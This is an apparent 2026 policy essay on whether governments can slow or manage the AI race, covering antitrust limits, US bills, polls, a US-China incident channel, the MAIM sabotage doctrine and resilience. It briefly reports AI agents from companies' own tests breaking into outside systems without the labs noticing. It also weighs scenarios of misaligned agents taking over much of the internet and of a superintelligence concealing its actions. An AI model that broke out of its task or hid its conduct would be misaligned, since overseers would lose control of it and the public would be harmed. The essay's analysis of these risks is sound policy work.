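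Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to slow down without government action. A company in a race needs its rivals to promise to slow down if it does, so that it doesn't have to fear being overtaken, but exchanging such promises is legally risky. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing them, since private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can already share many testing methods, while a joint limit on research looks more like competitors agreeing to hold back a product. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law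 that ordered every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other.

### What Washington might do

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the administration to avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". The administration's legislative plan would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws with a federal law. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, listed the plan as a proposal that Congress had not enacted.

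Federal preemption of state law matters because states have done more than Congress to regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas.

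Some campaigners for regulation doubted that Anthropic was sincere, because the company's earlier draft of a federal law had leaked. In a post in early December, Amodei conceded that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the draft as a finished bill. He promised that Anthropic would support all five elements of his outline, in the states as well as in Congress. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) ("Anthropic's CEO will push for US AI guardrails himself and wants federal rules as a minimum standard") carried the post. The company's positions on particular bills in 2027 will be better evidence of its sincerity than the promise.

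The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the precursor traits already describe existing products. Aguirre's line between tools and other systems has the same problem. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is much closer to Amodei's waiting period, and a compromise between the two is easier to imagine than the full bill passing.

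Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, those that favoured safety rules did well, and strong legislation became much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Sacks has already dismissed Amodei's outline as regulatory capture, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

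American public opinion favours a slower pace. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, which is unusual for a question about regulating an industry. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

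These poll answers make it safer for a politician to vote for a slowdown. They are weaker evidence that voters would punish one who didn't, because people can worry about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The polls also don't show which measures people would accept. A waiting period is easy to support because customers would hardly notice it, while a long halt would eventually leave them without better products.

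### Has anyone actually slowed down?

Few of the steps taken in 2026 have legal force, and the ones that do are not aimed at the speed of research.

| Step | Whom it binds | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order on early access | Nobody | Nothing, though companies that take part may release models later |
| Federal restrictions on particular models | Anthropic and OpenAI, while they lasted | Who could use the models |
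| White House Accord | Nobody legally | Nothing about speed |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Secrecy about safety |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, which can end it | Use of new models in AI research |
| Amodei's outline and the superintelligence ban | Nobody unless they become law | Development itself |

The two clearest cases of a company holding back are OpenAI's two-week stop over the summer and Anthropic's six-week delay. Each company announced its own restraint, and outsiders can't easily tell what it would have done otherwise. A run planned for November might have slipped for ordinary reasons, though moving more than 100 staff is harder to explain that way. In June, Anthropic wanted competitors to stop on the same terms, but this time it delayed without asking anything of them.

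No public measurement shows a slowdown in AI capabilities. On November 20, two months after the leaders of four of the largest laboratories had backed pacing, METR put the doubling time of time horizons at 3.6 months. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin notes. But companies had begun work on that autumn's models before anyone promised to slow down, so the effects of a real slowdown would appear only in 2027.

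Release dates will be a poor guide even then, because a company can hold a model back from customers while using it to build the next one. The share of computing power that each company uses to improve its models would be much more informative, and evaluators with employee-like access could check it. Neither the Accord nor Anthropic's 14-day rule requires companies to publish it.

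## What would managing the race look like if it cannot be stopped?

Governments that expect the AI race to continue can still try to make it less dangerous. They can warn each other about accidents, threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, build a coalition strong enough to set terms, or prepare society to withstand failures. Geist's 2016 advice to build a security culture and pursue informal diplomacy was an early example of this approach, and the White House Accord is a recent one.

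### Why ordinary arms control may not fit

Rivals usually manage a military competition by agreeing on limits that each side can check. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on whether this and other approaches could work for AGI, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control would be poorly suited to AGI.

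Vaynman and Volpe argue, much as Vaynman did with Coe, that inspectors may learn too much. Inspecting AI would expose commercial secrets as well as military ones, because a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

One proposal would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols, instead of limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce these standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant systems and shut others out of the market.

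The dead-zone argument is weaker for frontier training than for AI in general, because training needs data centres that satellites can see. The cartel does little about accidents in civilian laboratories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company's own test, so labelling military systems would not have stopped them.

### A channel for AI incidents

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), so the two governments could agree on warnings without settling their main technological dispute.

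Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while China announced one for "AI incidents". In both statements, which appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November. Xi went further, telling Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). That could include crimes that neither government would think to report as an incident.

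The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military working group on the subject met in Washington on November 2 and 3.

Bessent described the AI channel more fully in November. Each government would promptly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, and the two would share good practices for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

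EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the countries might start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

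The summit on November 19 did not visibly resolve these questions. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

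A day later, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying in one sentence both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control.

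An incident channel has good precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a channel helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

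A government also cannot warn of an AI incident until it knows about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice break-ins by their own agents. For a warning channel to work quickly, companies would need better monitoring and a duty to tell their governments what they find.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect the threatened country to sabotage the project and think the threat of sabotage can deter anyone from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

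A country could begin by spying on a rival's AI project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff already exists and want governments to make it more stable. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and strengthen America's chip industry.

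Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM requires it to act earlier, on a judgement about what a project might become. For the threat to deter anyone, the country must see the project, be able to stop it, know when to act and believe it can avoid a major war.

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned in 2025 that states could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Counting chips can also mislead, as Moonshot's efficient training showed. Spies can learn more than satellites. According to Brundage, RAND's experts found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. This weakness helps MAIM but also makes the models easier to steal.

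Sabotage can interrupt a project more easily than it can stop one for long. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran recovered within about a year. An AI company that loses a training run can restart from a saved copy. Destroying its chips would delay it longer, but that would probably require physical force.

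It is also unclear when a rival should act, because companies automate AI research gradually. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who worked on the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, argued that the trigger would have to come well before AI could rapidly improve itself, because rivals might otherwise have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to such critics that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would set it off. That seems right, but a vague trigger also makes it easier for a government to continue, believing it has not yet gone too far.

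A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let *p* be the chance that a project would give the rival dominance if nobody interfered, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, and *e* the chance that the attack would lead to war. If domination would cost the threatened country *L* and war would cost it *W*, attacking makes sense when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *e* × *W*

Suppose *L* is 100 and *W* is 300. The other figures in the table are also only illustrative.

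| Attack | Chance of stopping the project (*s*) | Chance of war (*e*) | Attacking makes sense if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking an ordinary data centre | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| Hacking a well-protected data centre | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Missile strike | 90% | 30% | Never |

In this example, the threat to bomb a data centre is not credible, so deterrence depends on hacking, and better computer security weakens it. In a paper on preventing attacks on AGI projects, Mueller lists protection and concealment among a government's options, along with threats of retaliation and reassurances such as sharing technology. A country that protects its data centres for its own safety also makes itself harder to deter through MAIM. Mueller also points out that covert attacks are hard to trace, so a government might blame a rival for a training run that failed on its own.

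The size of *L* depends on what superintelligence could do to a nuclear power. Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces or block every missile. The task is too complex, nobody could test the plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or cut its systems off from outside networks. If he is right, being second in AI would be much less dangerous than MAIM's supporters assume. With *L* at 30, hacking an ordinary data centre would make sense only if *p* exceeded 83%.

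Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly expected to lose his nuclear deterrent might still order an attack. Fearon's argument is therefore most useful if Chinese and American leaders accept it before a crisis.

### Staying ahead and negotiating from strength

Amodei proposed a coalition strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority, and they would share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would have more reason to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

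The Trump administration also values negotiating from strength. In May, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After Shenzhen, he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in foreign data centres.

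While behind in the race, China has so far agreed to talks and warnings, but not to any limit on its AI. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, since an American nuclear monopoly did not persuade Stalin to stop developing a bomb. America's lead in AI is much smaller, and Bessent himself put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, objects that the coalition might win and still be unable to control its AI. Like Aguirre, he wants a calculated limit on the risk of failure, and no published method for controlling superhuman AI provides one. He also doubts that companies are hiding such a method from their competitors. A company that had one would have reason to share it, because if it lost the race, it would be better off with a winner that could control its AI.

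That last point is strong if companies fear extinction, but a company might keep a method secret because it contains commercially valuable research. Supporters of the coalition can reply that a lead gives democracies time to solve the problem. But three to six months is well short of the year or two Amodei wants, and the coalition would use up its lead by taking that time.

Some people fear a permanent dictatorship more than a loss of control over AI. The two risks are linked, because a dictator can rule through AI only by controlling it. If there is a 40% chance that anyone could control it, the chance of that kind of dictatorship is at most 40%, while the chance of losing control is 60%. Someone who thinks control is likely has much more reason to worry about who gets it.

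Tegmark proposes that each government restrict its own companies to controllable AI tools, for its own safety. Neither country could then conquer the other, and nuclear deterrence would continue. This would require less trust than a treaty, but each government would still have to believe the other was not secretly building something stronger.

### Making failures less damaging

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want society to be able to absorb failures that nobody prevented. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many defences work better outside the model. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that thousands of people have received the same message from a stranger. The measures they propose for institutions include protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents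 and building technical expertise in government.

After Anthropic developed its Mythos model, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed security flaws that such a model could find. It planned to do the same with smaller banks. But a patch protects only the computers that install it. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm still spread through computers without the patch, disrupting British hospitals.

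Companies that make DNA for customers can check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that this screening often missed them. They worked with the companies on a fix, but the updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. An attacker could also look for a supplier that does not screen orders.

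Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI giving small groups access to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or helping them undermine trust within a society. Resilience is most useful if he is right that this is the main danger, because deterrence does little against such groups. Vaccines, protective equipment and screening would help no matter who made the AI, and they would also help against natural epidemics.

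Countries can also build defences without a rival's consent. The main difficulty is building them quickly enough. Developers took about 11 months to get the first Western COVID-19 vaccine from a published genetic sequence to emergency approval, which was exceptionally fast. If the time horizon of AI systems grew tenfold in a year, defences built against one model would have to work against a far stronger one.

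### What if the main danger is loss of control?

Amodei's forecast of misaligned agents taking over much of the internet is a useful test of these strategies. Suppose the agents came from an American company and also infected Chinese computers. Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that the infection was an accident and explain how to recognise the agents' software. Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, but an early warning with useful technical detail would be easier to believe. Well-maintained computers and offline backups would limit the damage.

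The threat of sabotage would not prevent the accident, because the developer never intended to release the agents. America's lead would not prevent it either, since American models would have caused it.

A superintelligence would be much harder to manage. It might find flaws faster than people could fix them and hide what it was doing until a warning came too late to help. Resilience would still reduce the number of easy targets, but nobody can show that it would be enough. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent anyone from building one. MAIM could help by stopping or slowing development, because a country might sabotage a rival's project if it feared the rival could not control the system.

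### An alternative to slowing down, or a preparation for it?

Kreps argues that moving faster could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger of war comes from a long period when governments do not know how close their rivals are to AGI. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret their actions. If she is right, managing the race well is an alternative to slowing it, and a slowdown might do harm.

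Brundage thinks competition itself makes companies careless. He notes that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did.

Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. But companies such as Anthropic keep much of this evidence secret, and secrecy would confuse rivals however fast the race moved. She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it comes much sooner, governments will have less time to build the openness her argument relies on.

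Some management measures would make a later slowdown easier. To run the incident channel, American and Chinese officials would have to agree on what counts as a serious failure, and they could use the same definition to decide when to pause. Companies that detect and report incidents quickly would also be easier to supervise under a treaty. Better protection for model weights would reduce what a secret project could gain by stealing them.

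Other measures would make a slowdown harder. A country that put its data centres underground to protect them from sabotage would also hide them from inspectors. A coalition that used its lead to isolate China would give Beijing more reason to catch up before negotiating. If governments want to keep the option of slowing down, they should favour incident reporting, secure model weights and resilience over measures that hide AI projects or speed them up.
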